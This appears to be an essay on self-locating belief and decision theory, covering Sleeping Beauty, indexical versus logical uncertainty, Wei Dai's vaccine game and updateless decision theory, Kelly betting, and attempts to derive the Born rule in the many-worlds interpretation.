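An agent that knew every digit of pi could still be unsure where in the world it is. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Because they already know every fact about the world, Lewis concludes that they lack another kind of knowledge.

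Knowing which person you are affects what you do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

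Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, credits Lewis with the usual way to represent such beliefs, which uses centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a position in it, such as a person and a time. The two gods know which world they are in but not which centre. Someone who accepts many worlds and faces the photon-triggered doomsday device considers one world with two centres, one in the surviving branches and one in the others. If a digit of pi triggers the device instead, she considers two worlds, in each of which everyone has the same fate.

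Centred worlds do not help represent uncertainty about the digit itself. Lewis notes, but sets aside, the problem that 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 both hold in every possible world, although believing one is different from believing the other. One of the two worlds that the digit bettor considers must therefore be impossible.

### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known puzzle about centred beliefs is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. The puzzle is how confident she should then be that the coin landed heads.

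In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) quotes Elga's arguments for the two popular answers. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because Beauty knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake up either way, so she learns nothing new by waking. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because about a third of the wakings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times.

Elga was a thirder. He argued that "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally likely, since Beauty cannot tell them apart. The researchers could also toss the coin after Monday's waking, so if she learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. All three centred possibilities then have a probability of 1/3.

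Each answer corresponds to the fair price of a bet under one way of scoring, and a halfer and a thirder can agree on both prices. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can pay p dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She gains 1 − p on heads, when she buys one ticket, and loses 2p on tails, when she buys two. She breaks even on average when 1 − p = 2p, so her fair price is 1/3 of a dollar. If the researchers honour only one purchase per experiment, she loses only p on tails, and her fair price is 1/2 of a dollar.

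In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) therefore looks for the right decision instead of the right probability. He finds that the decision depends on whether agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. For example, suppose that tails produces two copies of Beauty instead of waking one person twice, and that each copy buys a ticket. If the copies care about their total winnings, they should pay up to 1/3 of a dollar each. If they care about their average winnings, they should pay up to 1/2.

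Peter Lewis, in *Credence and self-location*, accepts both numbers as probabilities. He argues that Beauty should give "heads" a probability of 1/2 and "heads and it is Monday" a probability of 1/3. She cannot use both as ticket prices at a single waking, because after heads she is awake only on Monday, so the two tickets always pay the same. If she bought the first for 50 cents and sold the second for 34, she would lose 16 cents every time. Lewis's proposal needs a rule that connects the two probabilities to different ways of scoring bets.

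### Does the answer depend on the coin?

Garrabrant describes a view on which the right answer depends on whether the coin is indexical or logical. If the coin is indexical, all three wakings happen, and Beauty can count them to get the thirder's answer. If it is logical, only one of the two histories is consistent with arithmetic, so she cannot compare two real wakings with one that never occurs. She will wake whatever the digit of pi is, and the digit does not depend on her waking.

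Garrabrant makes a slip in stating the thirder view. In his version, Beauty wakes twice on tails, and the researchers ask her for the probability of tails. The thirder's answer should then be 2/3, but Garrabrant counts tails as one case out of three and gives 1/3. The mistake is easy to make because authors differ on which side of the coin leads to two wakings. In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014), for example, Beauty wakes twice on heads and once on tails.

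The slip does not affect his reasoning, but the reasoning has other problems. Beauty will also wake whatever the photon does, so her certainty of waking cannot be a reason to treat the digit differently from the photon. The thirder's argument from repetition also works for logical coins. If the researchers used a new remote digit in each experiment, about half the digits would be odd, and a third of the wakings would still come after a digit with the parity that leads to a single waking.

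The ticket prices are also the same if Beauty's utility is linear in money. With a photon, she gains 1 − p in half of the branches by weight and loses 2p in the other half. With a digit, she either gains 1 − p in every branch or loses 2p in every branch, with equal probability. The average is the same, so she should pay up to 1/3 of a dollar for either ticket if every purchase counts.

The type of coin matters if she cares about all the branches together and her utility is concave. Suppose she starts with $1, and her utility is the square root of her average wealth over all branches, weighted by branch weight. With the photon, this average is certain, and buying tickets does not lower it as long as p is at most 1/3. With the digit, she should buy only if

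½√(2 − p) + ½√(1 − 2p) ≥ 1,

which holds up to a price of about 27 cents. Her price thus does depend on the coin, as Garrabrant's suggestion implies, but the logical coin lowers it from 33 cents to 27 instead of raising it to 50. The change reflects her attitude to world-level risk, not a different view about how likely heads is.

### The vaccine game

For the Beauty with square-root utility, the value of an extra dollar in one branch depends on how much money she has in the others. The cryptographer Wei Dai argued in 2009 that this dependence undermines the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The axiom seems reasonable when the probabilities concern which possible world is actual, because only one of them is, and what would have happened in the others should not affect what one wants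 in this one. But if the probabilities concern which copy one is, all the copies exist, and what is best for one may depend on what the others receive.

Dai illustrates this with a game. Someone copies you in your sleep, and the original and the clone wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. Only one vaccine is effective, and you want at least one of you to receive it. The probability that vaccine A is the effective one is q. You both reason the same way, so you press the same button.

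| Button | If A is effective | If B is effective | Chance that at least one is immune | Each copy's chance of immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both immune | Neither immune | q | q |
| B | Neither immune | Both immune | 1 − q | 1 − q |
| C | Original immune | Clone immune | 1 | 1/2 |

Pressing C is the best choice, since it is certain to succeed. But if you give "I get vaccine A" a utility of a and "I get vaccine B" a utility of b, no values of a and b make C strictly better than both other buttons. You are equally likely to be the original or the clone, so C has an expected utility of ½a + ½b, which is never higher than both a and b.

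If your counterpart is getting vaccine A, you would rather get B, and if your counterpart is getting B, you would rather get A. Your preference between the vaccines reverses when the rest of the mixture changes, which violates the independence axiom.

Defining outcomes as whole worlds removes the problem. If every outcome in which at least one copy is immune has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, the buttons have expected utilities of q, 1 − q and 1 (fourth column of the table). The independence axiom still applies to the uncertainty about which vaccine is effective, but the probability of being the original no longer enters the calculation, because "the original gets A and the clone gets B" describes the same world from either room. Dai concluded that until someone explains what role the probability of being at a location plays in a decision, it is unclear what debates about Sleeping Beauty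 are about.

Buttons A and C offer matched gambles. Suppose an unknown mathematical fact determines which vaccine is effective, and q is 1/2. Button A is then a logical gamble, because either both copies are immune or neither is. Button C is an indexical gamble, in which exactly one copy is immune. Each copy has an even chance of immunity with either button, but the surviving share m is 0 or 1 under A and certain to be 1/2 under C.

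Dai's argument therefore depends on the goal he chose. An agent whose utility is simply m is indifferent between A and C when q is 1/2. It can give each copy's immunity a fixed value, add up the values, and satisfy the independence axiom for indexical chances too. When q is 0.6, this agent presses A, while the square-root agent still presses C and switches to A only when q is above about 0.71. The axiom fails for indexical chances when one copy's payoff changes the value of another's.

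One of Dai's readers asked what was so interesting about the game and restated it with two ordinary people in separate rooms. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and both win $100 if they select different numbers. The problem doesn't depend on copying, since any two players who cannot talk face it too. But solving it still means assigning a value to the pair of button presses instead of to each one, which supports Dai's point about local payoffs.

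### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai later proposed a theory that evaluates choices in this way. He asks how an AI's decision algorithm should choose an output given an input that contains all the AI's memories and sensory data. In the vaccine game, the two copies have the same input and run the same algorithm, so they must return the same output. An agent that identifies itself with the algorithm does not need to ask which copy it is.

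The agent has a list of programs P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of which represents a universe it cares about. A program may run the agent's algorithm in one place, in many places or nowhere. For every possible output, the agent considers how all the programs would run if its algorithm returned that output. It then chooses the Y that maximises

Σ P<sub>Y</sub>(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>, …) × U(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>, …),

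where E<sub>1</sub> is a complete history of P<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub> is a complete history of P<sub>2</sub>, and the sum runs over all the combinations of histories that the agent cannot rule out. The probabilities P<sub>Y</sub> come from what Dai calls the agent's mathematical intuition. They are needed because the agent is not logically omniscient and cannot be sure how the programs would run.

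This became known as updateless decision theory, because the agent never revises the weights of the programs when it receives an input. It ignores a program only if the agent's output cannot affect what happens there. In the puzzle called counterfactual mugging, the agent therefore pays after losing a coin toss, because it would have gained from being willing to pay if it had won. Dai's original version chooses an output for the input it receives. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) also describes Dai's improved version, which chooses a policy, meaning an output for every possible input. The two versions agree in the vaccine game because both copies receive the same input.

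McAllister defines the agent's utility function and mathematical intuition separately, and the two kinds of uncertainty enter the decision differently. If copies or branches receive different payoffs, that difference is part of the histories, and U assigns a value to the whole combination. If the agent does not know a digit of pi, several combinations of histories are possible, and the agent averages their utilities using P<sub>Y</sub>. U can therefore be concave in the surviving share m, but the average over logical possibilities is always linear.

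The doomsday preference has this structure, which also gives a reason to average over digits after applying the curve instead of before. The smooth ambiguity model lacked such a reason. But Dai doesn't defend the linear average. He calls expected utility maximisation a "temporary placeholder" until someone works out how to deal with mathematical uncertainty. His theory explains why an agent may treat indexical and logical uncertainty differently, but doesn't prove that the agent should treat logical gambles in the ordinary way.

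### Weights as preferences

In Garrabrant's summary of the theory, indexical uncertainty is a matter of preference and logical uncertainty is a matter of belief. Someone who prefers a 99 percent indexical chance of a reward to a 1 percent chance prefers a universe in which 99 percent of her copies receive it to one in which 1 percent do. The distinction does not affect most decisions, because the agent multiplies weights by payoffs and adds the results, and the sum is the same whether the weights measure belief or concern.

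People who weight the copies differently will value the same bet differently. A participant in a discussion of Dai's ideas imagined that you split into 1,000,001 branches, each of which wakes up in a hotel room. A million of the rooms are in one hotel, and the remaining room is in another. If you care equally about every branch, you should act as though you were almost certainly in the large hotel. If you care equally about the two hotels, you should give each a weight of 1/2. Suppose every branch can buy a ticket that pays $1 if its holder is in the small hotel. The ticket is worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent on the first view and 50 cents on the second, and updateless decision theory is compatible with either price.

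Caring more about a branch does not mean hoping to be in it. Garrabrant gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Someone who cares nine times as much about the futures with heads would rather receive a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, but she isn't hoping for heads.

Garrabrant argues that people can still be wrong about such chances, because some weights depend on others. Someone who doesn't know the coin is biased may give heads a weight of 1/2 because she cares most about simple universes, in which coins keep behaving as they have in the past. Her weight for this coin is then a mistake by her own standards, just as someone can be wrong about which means will serve her ends. On this view, only her basic concern for simple universes cannot be mistaken. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a person with strange basic weights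 is mistaken about the world.

Some preferences over universes can't be represented by weights. In another discussion, a participant compared an agent that cares about the total amount of chocolate it gets in two world-programs with one that cares about the product of the two amounts. The first acts as though each program had a probability of 1/2. The second prefers two bars in each program to four bars in either one and none in the other. No weighted sum gives this ranking, because the sum for the equal split is the average of the sums for the two unequal splits, so it can't be higher than both.

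Garrabrant considers the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty provisional. If he came to believe that logically inconsistent universes exist, he would treat logical uncertainty as a matter of preference too.

### Three boxes

Dai gives his clearest example of what his theory permits in the comments on his essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). You choose one of three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and contains one or the other depending on a coin toss. If the outcomes are just pieces of fruit, the third box has an expected utility of ½u(apple) + ½u(orange), minus the value of a penny, so at least one of the free boxes must be better.

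An updateless agent can choose the third, opaque box. Suppose the coin lands heads in program P<sub>1</sub> and tails in program P<sub>2</sub>. The agent may prefer an apple in one program and an orange in the other to the same fruit in both. For instance, its utility could be the square root of the share of programs in which it gets an apple, plus the square root of the share in which it gets an orange. Each free box then gives a utility of 1, while the opaque box gives 2 × √½, or about 1.41, before subtracting the penny. Dai points out that this agent has no belief about whether the real world is P<sub>1</sub> or P<sub>2</sub>.

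The type of coin matters, but Dai doesn't specify it. If a digit of pi decides what is in the opaque box, the fruit is the same in every program that uses that digit. The agent then assigns equal logical probability to apples everywhere and oranges everywhere. Both outcomes score 1, so it keeps its penny and takes a free box. An agent with the same utility function would pay the penny if the coin toss were indexical.

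Several people in the discussion thought ordinary expected utility theory could explain the choice. One suggested a taste for variety, since a person who has just eaten an apple may prefer an orange, but Dai stipulated that the universe ends after this one piece of fruit. Another participant added that randomness is a poor way to get variety, except for people who have amnesia or cannot communicate, because anyone else can alternate.

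Someone else asked whether the chooser might like things in opaque boxes. Dai answered that the box only framed the problem and that three identical buttons would work as well. One participant objected that buttons in different positions are not quite identical, and another said they pick the third option whenever nothing else matters. Explaining the choice by such tastes raises the familiar problem of redescribing outcomes.

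A more practical objection was that anyone with a penny could toss it to choose between the free boxes and keep the penny. This seems right, provided the penny lands differently in different programs. But it only shows that the third box is overpriced. The agent would still rather toss the penny than pick either fruit outright, and a utility function over single pieces of fruit cannot explain a strict preference for tossing.

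Dai also corrected his own argument. A person might want an apple if the coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails. For that person, an opaque box with that arrangement is the best one, even under the independence axiom. Independence only forbids preferring both this box and its opposite to the two transparent ones, because the first preference requires an orange to be better than an apple on tails and the second requires the reverse.

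Near the end of the discussion, a participant asked whether expected utility theory allows the utility function to take states of the world as inputs. It does, and this is probably the best reply to Dai's example. If an outcome is the complete list of what happens in P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub>, choosing the third box maximises expected utility. Dai's agent departs from the theory only if outcomes are defined as local payoffs.

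### Betting for growth

Sleeping Beauty's fair prices don't depend on how much money she has. Abramowitz instead lets her bet any fraction of her wealth at even odds, both before she goes to sleep and at each waking. She has to choose a fraction because she doesn't know how much money she has left. If she bets a fraction b on tails at every waking, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − b and tails multiplies it by (1 + b)².

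To maximise her expected wealth, she would have to stake everything every time, including before she sleeps. She would end up with eight times her money or nothing, and if she repeated the experiment often enough, she would be certain to go bankrupt. To maximise long-run growth instead, she should bet nothing before she sleeps and a fixed fraction b of her wealth each time she wakes. About half the coins land heads over many experiments, so her wealth grows by a factor of about √((1 − b)(1 + b)²) per experiment. This is largest when b is 1/3, which gives growth of about 9 percent. Gamblers call the rule of maximising long-run growth the Kelly criterion, and it amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

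Abramowitz claims that the best plan in advance and the best choice on waking are identical. For logarithmic utility and a thirder, the algebra confirms this:

| Point of view | Probability of heads | Quantity to maximise | Best b |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 1/2 | ½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b) | 1/3 |
| On waking, as a thirder | 1/3 | ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b) | 1/3 |
| On waking, as a halfer | 1/2 | ½ log(1 − b) + ½ log(1 + b) | 0 |

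The first quantity is 1.5 times the second, so the same b maximizes both. A halfer who evaluates each bet separately would not bet, even though she planned on Sunday to stake a third.

The agreement depends on the logarithm, which turns the product of two bets into a sum, so Beauty can consider each bet separately. If her utility is instead the square root of her final wealth, the best plan in advance maximises ½√(1 − b) + ½(1 + b), so she should stake 3/4. A thirder who wakes up and evaluates a single bet maximises ⅓√(1 − b) + ⅔√(1 + b) and stakes only 3/5. The two answers agree again if she takes into account that on tails she also makes the same bet at the other waking. With that bet fixed at 3/4, the best stake for this one is also 3/4.

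Even this more careful reasoning does not always find the best plan. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, study agents that forget what they have done. In one of their examples, an agent passes up to three exits that it cannot tell apart. It receives 10 for leaving at the third exit, 1 for passing all three, and nothing for leaving earlier. If it continues with probability c each time, its expected payoff is

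c³ + 10c²(1 − c).

The best c is 20/27, or about 74 percent, which gives an average payoff of 1.83. But an agent that plans to always leave at the first exit would see no reason to change its plan, even though no plan is worse. If it continued just once, it would only reach the next exit and leave there with nothing. The best plan always passes this test, meaning the agent can't gain by deviating once, but some worse plans pass too. Finding the best plan is computationally hard in general, so Tewolde and colleagues mostly look for plans that pass the test.

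Abramowitz also shows that a halfer who accepts any bet that seems to increase her growth rate can lose money for certain. Before she sleeps, the researchers offer her a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and cuts it by about 34 percent on heads. At each waking, they offer one that increases her wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by about 32 percent on tails. She accepts every bet and ends up about 1.5 percent poorer if the coin lands heads and about 8 percent poorer if it lands tails. A thirder refuses the waking bet, and Abramowitz proves that no set of bets of this kind can guarantee her a loss.

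The halfer loses because she ignores that she will make the waking bet twice if the coin lands tails. An updateless Beauty would evaluate the policy of accepting the bet at every waking. This policy multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on heads and by about 0.46 on tails, so it lowers her growth rate and she refuses. She doesn't have to decide whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

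She does have to decide whether to count her wealth in other branches. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her average wealth over all branches. If the coin is a digit of pi, staking everything on tails risks leaving her with nothing in every branch, so she stakes a third of her wealth at each waking. If the coin is a photon, she only has to maximize the average. Staking everything at each waking doubles it, because she ends up with four times as much money in half the branch weight and none in the other half. After ten experiments, each with a new photon, her average wealth is 1,024 times what it was, but she is bankrupt in 99.9 percent of the branch weight.

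## Should a believer in many worlds weight branches like chances?

When Beauty bets on a photon, she can ignore her logarithm and maximise her average wealth over the branches. Some physicists and philosophers argue that every rational believer in many worlds must rank quantum gambles by such a weighted average. If they are right, and if the same average also ranks quantum gambles against bets on a digit of pi, then utility is linear in the surviving share m and Garrabrant's preference for the indexical coin disappears.

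### Branches and their weights

After a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, quantum theory describes it as a superposition, or sum, of two states, "reflected" and "passed". Each state has a coefficient called its amplitude. If the theory applies to everything, a detector that registers the photon also ends up in a superposition, and so does anyone who reads it. Nobody sees a half-reflected photon; one part of the sum contains a person who sees that it reflected, and the other contains a person who sees that it passed.

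The physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that this sum describes the world as it is. The philosopher David Wallace defends the view in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026). Air, light and everything else nearby quickly pick up traces of the result. This process, called decoherence, stops the two parts of the sum from affecting each other. Each part then develops like an ordinary world, so physicists call it a branch. Branching also happens outside experiments. For example, a cosmic ray both hits and misses a strand of DNA, and before long there are branches with and without a mutated cell.

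The weight of a branch is the square of the size of its amplitude. At the mirror both amplitudes are 1/√2, so each branch has a weight of 1/2. Under quantum theory's Born rule, these weights are probabilities. If a branch of weight w<sub>0</sub> splits, and the resulting branches where X happens have a total weight of w<sub>X</sub>, an observer in the original branch should give X a probability of w<sub>X</sub>/w<sub>0</sub>.

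Wallace argues against the simpler method of counting branches because there is no definite number of them. A description that yields 100 branches at one scale may yield 10,000 at a finer one, and the ratios between the counts need not converge. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, adds that simple counting contradicts itself. Suppose the photon leaves one "reflected" branch and one "passed" branch, so counting gives each result a probability of 1/2. Someone in the "reflected" branch then makes an unrelated measurement with two results. Two of the three branches now contain a reflected photon, so counting gives reflection a probability of 2/3, although nothing has happened to the photon. For quantum gambles, the surviving share therefore has to be a share of weight.

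This does not explain why anyone should care about branches in proportion to their weight. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, points out that decision theory has a similar gap when there is only one world. Its axioms allow an agent to give heads a probability of 99/100 on a coin that looks fair. Most philosophers fill the gap by adding the principle that people should match their degrees of belief to known chances. Wallace thinks one can prove the corresponding principle in many worlds.

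### Deutsch's proof for two equal branches

The physicist David Deutsch published the original argument in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999). He considers games whose payoffs depend on a quantum measurement. The value of a game is the sure payoff that the player finds exactly as good. Deutsch assumes nothing about probability, but he does make three assumptions about value:

- Adding a fixed sum to every payoff raises the value of the game by that sum (additivity).
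- Swapping a prize for another of equal value leaves the value of the game unchanged (substitutibility).
- If one side of a bet is worth V, the other side is worth −V (the zero-sum rule).

Suppose a player values dollars linearly, and a game worth V to her pays $1 if the photon reflects and $4 if it passes. Someone on the other side of the bet receives −$1 or −$4, and by the zero-sum rule that side is worth −V. Adding $5 to both of those payoffs makes them $4 and $1, and by additivity the value becomes $5 − V. This is the original game with the two results exchanged. Since the amplitudes are equal, exchanging the results does not change the quantum state, so the game is again worth V. Therefore V = $5 − V, and V is $2.50, the average of the two payoffs.

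Deutsch extends this result to any number of equal branches by replacing prizes with games of the same value. If the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, he adds a measurement that splits the heavier branch in half, giving three equal branches. He handles irrational weights by bounding them above and below with fractions. The value of any game is then the weighted average of its payoffs. If survival pays 1 and destruction pays 0, a photon-triggered doomsday device has a value of m.

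In the same year, Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, objected that Deutsch's derivation fails because it contains hidden assumptions about probability. The zero-sum rule is a plausible candidate. Deutsch notes that in ordinary decision theory the rule holds because the expected values of opposite payoffs cancel out, but he still takes it as an axiom because the rule itself does not mention probabilities.

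A cautious player need not accept this assumption. Suppose she values a game at its average payoff minus a quarter of the gap between its highest and lowest payoffs. The game above is then worth $1.75 to her and taking the other side is worth −$3.25, so the two values do not sum to zero. (Buchak's risk-averse agent with r(p) = p² gives the same two values to an even gamble.) The proof's assumption therefore excludes anyone who dislikes a spread of payoffs, whether across possibilities or across branches.

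### What Wallace's axioms require

Wallace replaced these assumptions with a longer list and a formal proof. His agent believes in many worlds and knows the quantum state of her branch. She ranks acts, meaning physical processes she could set off, such as preparing a photon, measuring it and paying out money in each branch. The critical preprint *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008, later revised) sorts the ten axioms into three groups. Four of them concern which acts are available, for instance that the agent could split a branch further or erase a record. Two are general principles of rationality, and four apply only to many worlds. The last two groups restrict what the agent may prefer:

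| Axiom | What it requires | A preference it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent ranks all available acts without cycles | A over B, B over C, and C over A |
| Diachronic Consistency | Plans agree with the preferences of the successors who will carry them out | Wanting one's successors to lead different lives |
| Microstate indifference | Microscopic details within a branch do not matter | Wanting a cheque to have an even number of molecules |
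| Branching Indifference | Splitting does not matter if every successor gets the same reward | Wanting more branches for their own sake |
| State Supervenience | Two acts that produce the same physical state are equally good | Caring how that state came about |
| Solution Continuity | A small enough change to the acts cannot overturn a preference | Needing only one branch to survive |

Saunders gives the core of the proof for two equal branches. In the plain procedure, a detector records whether a photon "reflected" or "passed". In the altered procedure, a machine then swaps the two records, so a photon that reflected ends up with the record "passed". The agent should expect "reflected" under the plain procedure exactly as much as "passed" under the altered one, because both follow from the same event. But when the amplitudes are equal, the two procedures end in the same state, with half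 the weight on each record, so she should expect "reflected" as much under one procedure as under the other. She must therefore expect "reflected" and "passed" equally.

Saunders concedes that the final states will differ in microscopic ways, and that the argument needs an agent who does not care about those differences. He also defends the agent's indifference to splitting, arguing that decoherence splits branches all the time and nobody can prevent it, so it makes no sense to require people to care about it. In *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016), he adds that someone uncertain which of several people she will turn out to be should be indifferent between them if they differ only in ways that don't matter to her.

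The symmetry argument shows that neither branch may count for more than the other, but not that the agent must add the branches together, since a square-root agent also treats equal branches alike. The requirement to add them depends on an axiom called Diachronic Consistency, which the physicist J. Finkelstein paraphrases in *Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009). Suppose an act splits the agent, and each successor will then choose between two further acts, H and H′. Under Finkelstein's paraphrase, if no successor prefers H′ to H, the agent must not prefer the plan that ends in H′. If at least one successor also prefers H, the agent must prefer the plan that ends in H.

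The agent can then evaluate each branch without looking at the others. If she replaces one successor's prize with another that this successor finds equally good, the whole plan stays equally good. This is the independence axiom with branches in place of chances. Wei Dai designed the vaccine game to make people doubt this axiom.

Few of the theorem's critics dispute the derivation. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) checked it line by line and suggested corrections, and the sequel, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics II* (2018), calls it mostly correct. The sequel's objections are to the axioms. For example, it objects that Wallace never explains why an agent's preferences in one branch must not depend on what the agent knows about the others.

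### The Egalitarian

Finkelstein tests the axioms by describing agents who violate them but seem rational. One, the Egalitarian, values dollars linearly and wants her descendants in different branches to fare as equally as possible. She prefers a game that pays $2 or $3 with equal weight to one that pays $1 or $4, although both average $2.50.

Finkelstein does not specify how much the Egalitarian would give up for equality, so suppose she uses the cautious player's score. The two games then score 2.25 and 1.75. Now suppose she splits into two successors of equal weight. The first can take a sure $2.40 or play the $1-or-$4 game, and the second is about to play a game of the same kind. The first successor is also an Egalitarian, and takes the $2.40 because the game scores only 1.75. Before the split, however, the original Egalitarian wants the first successor to play. The gap between her richest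 and poorest descendants will be $3 either way, so playing raises the average from $2.45 to $2.50 without reducing equality. Her preference before the split conflicts with her successor's preference after it, which violates Diachronic Consistency.

Finkelstein compares an agent about to branch to a grandparent who wants two cousins to do equally well, a wish that neither child's parent needs to share. He sees nothing irrational in that. He also points out that an agent who follows the Born rule cares about the weights of her descendants' branches, though the descendants themselves do not.

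According to Finkelstein, Wallace answers that an occasional violation may be excusable but a general one would make agency impossible, since agents branch trillions of times per second. Finkelstein replies that nobody makes decisions that often. This is a good reply to the point about frequency, but Wallace could still insist that people make plans every day that their successors have to carry out.

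The Egalitarian prefers the logical coin, so her preference does not support Garrabrant's view. With survival worth 1 and destruction worth 0, the photon device has an average of 1/2 and a gap of 1 between her luckiest and unluckiest descendants, so it scores 1/4. The digit device, which is the logical coin, treats all her descendants alike, so it scores 1 or 0 with equal probability, or 1/2 on average.

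The Egalitarian is also a counterexample only because Finkelstein stipulates that she values dollars linearly. If she valued a dollar sum in each branch at its square root, the two games would average about 1.57 and 1.5, and the theorem would permit her preference. Wallace holds that calling one reward twice as valuable as another means that a 50 percent chance of the first is as good as the second for certain. But a believer in many worlds can measure value using bets on photons or bets on digits of pi, and the results may differ. In that case, the Egalitarian looks risk neutral in bets on digits and risk averse in bets on photons.

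Another of Finkelstein's characters, the Optimist, ranks games by their largest payoff in any branch, much like the agent in an earlier section who needs only one surviving branch. Solution Continuity excludes him because his preferences change abruptly when the weight of the best branch reaches zero, and nobody could know that a weight is exactly zero. Finkelstein then imagines a Stoic who accepts this point. After any game there will be some branch, however light, in which all the money in the universe has tunnelled into his pocket, so he is indifferent between all games. A digit device will also malfunction in some branches of tiny weight, so an agent who needs only one surviving branch is again indifferent between the coins.

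### From photons to digits

Wallace's agent knows the quantum state, so his theorem covers only quantum gambles. Any increasing function of the weighted average ranks those gambles in the same order as the average itself. If survival is all that is at stake, the square-root agent prefers a larger share of survivors, just as the linear agent does, and satisfies every axiom in the table. The two agents disagree only when a gamble depends on a digit of pi. The theorem therefore does not by itself refute the preference for the indexical coin.

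It can be extended, though. Suppose that Diachronic Consistency also applies to agents who have not computed the digit, and consider a crossed device that depends on both the photon and the digit:

| | Digit odd | Digit even |
|---|---|---|
| Photon reflects | Earth ends | Earth survives |
| Photon passes | Earth survives | Earth ends |

Whatever the digit is, half the branch weight survives, so the crossed device is exactly as good as the indexical coin. Once the photon has landed, the successors in each branch face an even logical chance of destruction, as they would under the logical coin. If they care only about their own branch, they are indifferent between the crossed device and the logical coin. By Diachronic Consistency, the agent must be indifferent too. The indexical coin is then exactly as good as the logical one, so u(1/2) lies halfway between u(0) and u(1).

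The square-root agent breaks this rule. It values the crossed device at 0.707 and would choose it over a logical gamble with a 60 percent chance of total survival. After the photon lands, its successors in both branches would prefer the gamble.

As with the earlier ticket that depended on both a photon and a digit, the conflict disappears if the successors still take the other branches into account. The argument for linear utility therefore assumes that the successors ignore every branch but their own. According to the 2018 sequel, Wallace gives no justification for this assumption.

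### Caring about successors

Decision theory is supposed to guide choices under uncertainty, but someone who knows she will split may not be uncertain of anything. Hilary Greaves argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003) that she isn't, because she knows exactly what will happen, including what will happen to her. One successor will see the photon reflect and another will see it pass, and there is no further fact about which of them is her.

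Greaves thinks decision theory still applies, because a person's reasons to care about her future also hold when she has several futures. Wallace agrees on this point. He writes that a successor's hopes and goals are related to one's own in the usual way, and that it is hard to see why they should matter less because there is another successor. Greaves reads the numbers that Deutsch and Wallace derive as a measure of how much the agent cares about each branch, which philosophers call a caring measure.

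This reading weakens the proof. Deutsch tacitly relies on what Wallace calls Measurement Neutrality, the assumption that an agent is indifferent between two ways of measuring the same quantity on the same state for the same rewards. That is plausible for someone who is simply unsure of the result, but less so for someone who cares about successors, since two devices may produce different patterns of branches. Greaves therefore concludes that believers in many worlds should accept caring about successors in proportion to branch weight as a basic principle of rationality. She takes the theorem to show that this principle is coherent, not that anyone who rejects it is mistaken.

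A caring measure resembles Garrabrant's view of weights as preferences, but an agent can care about branches in proportion to their weights without adding up the weighted results. For example, a parent who loves two children equally can still want them to have different careers, so the value the parent places on one child's career depends on the other's.

### Uncertainty after the split

Sebens and Carroll place the uncertainty just after the split. They derive the Born rule without a theory of choice, from the single principle that changing only a local system's surroundings should not affect the probabilities someone assigns to results in that system.

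Suppose a detector drives two screens. In the first branch they show a heart and a club, and in the second a diamond and a spade. The observer has not looked at either. If the second screen were wired the other way round, the first branch would show a heart and a spade, and the second a diamond and a club. The second screen's wiring does not affect the probability of a heart on the first screen, so the first branch is equally probable under both wirings. By the same principle, the probability of a spade is also the same under both wirings. The spade appears in the second branch under the original wiring and in the first under the new one, so the two original branches are equally probable. Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal weights and obtain the Born rule.

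To apply these probabilities to bets, they consider a $20 ticket that pays $50 if one of two equal results occurs. After the split, and before looking, every successor gives that result a probability of 1/2 and so values the ticket at $25, which is $5 more than its price. All of the successors will wish the agent had bought it, so it seems reasonable for her to buy it before the split.

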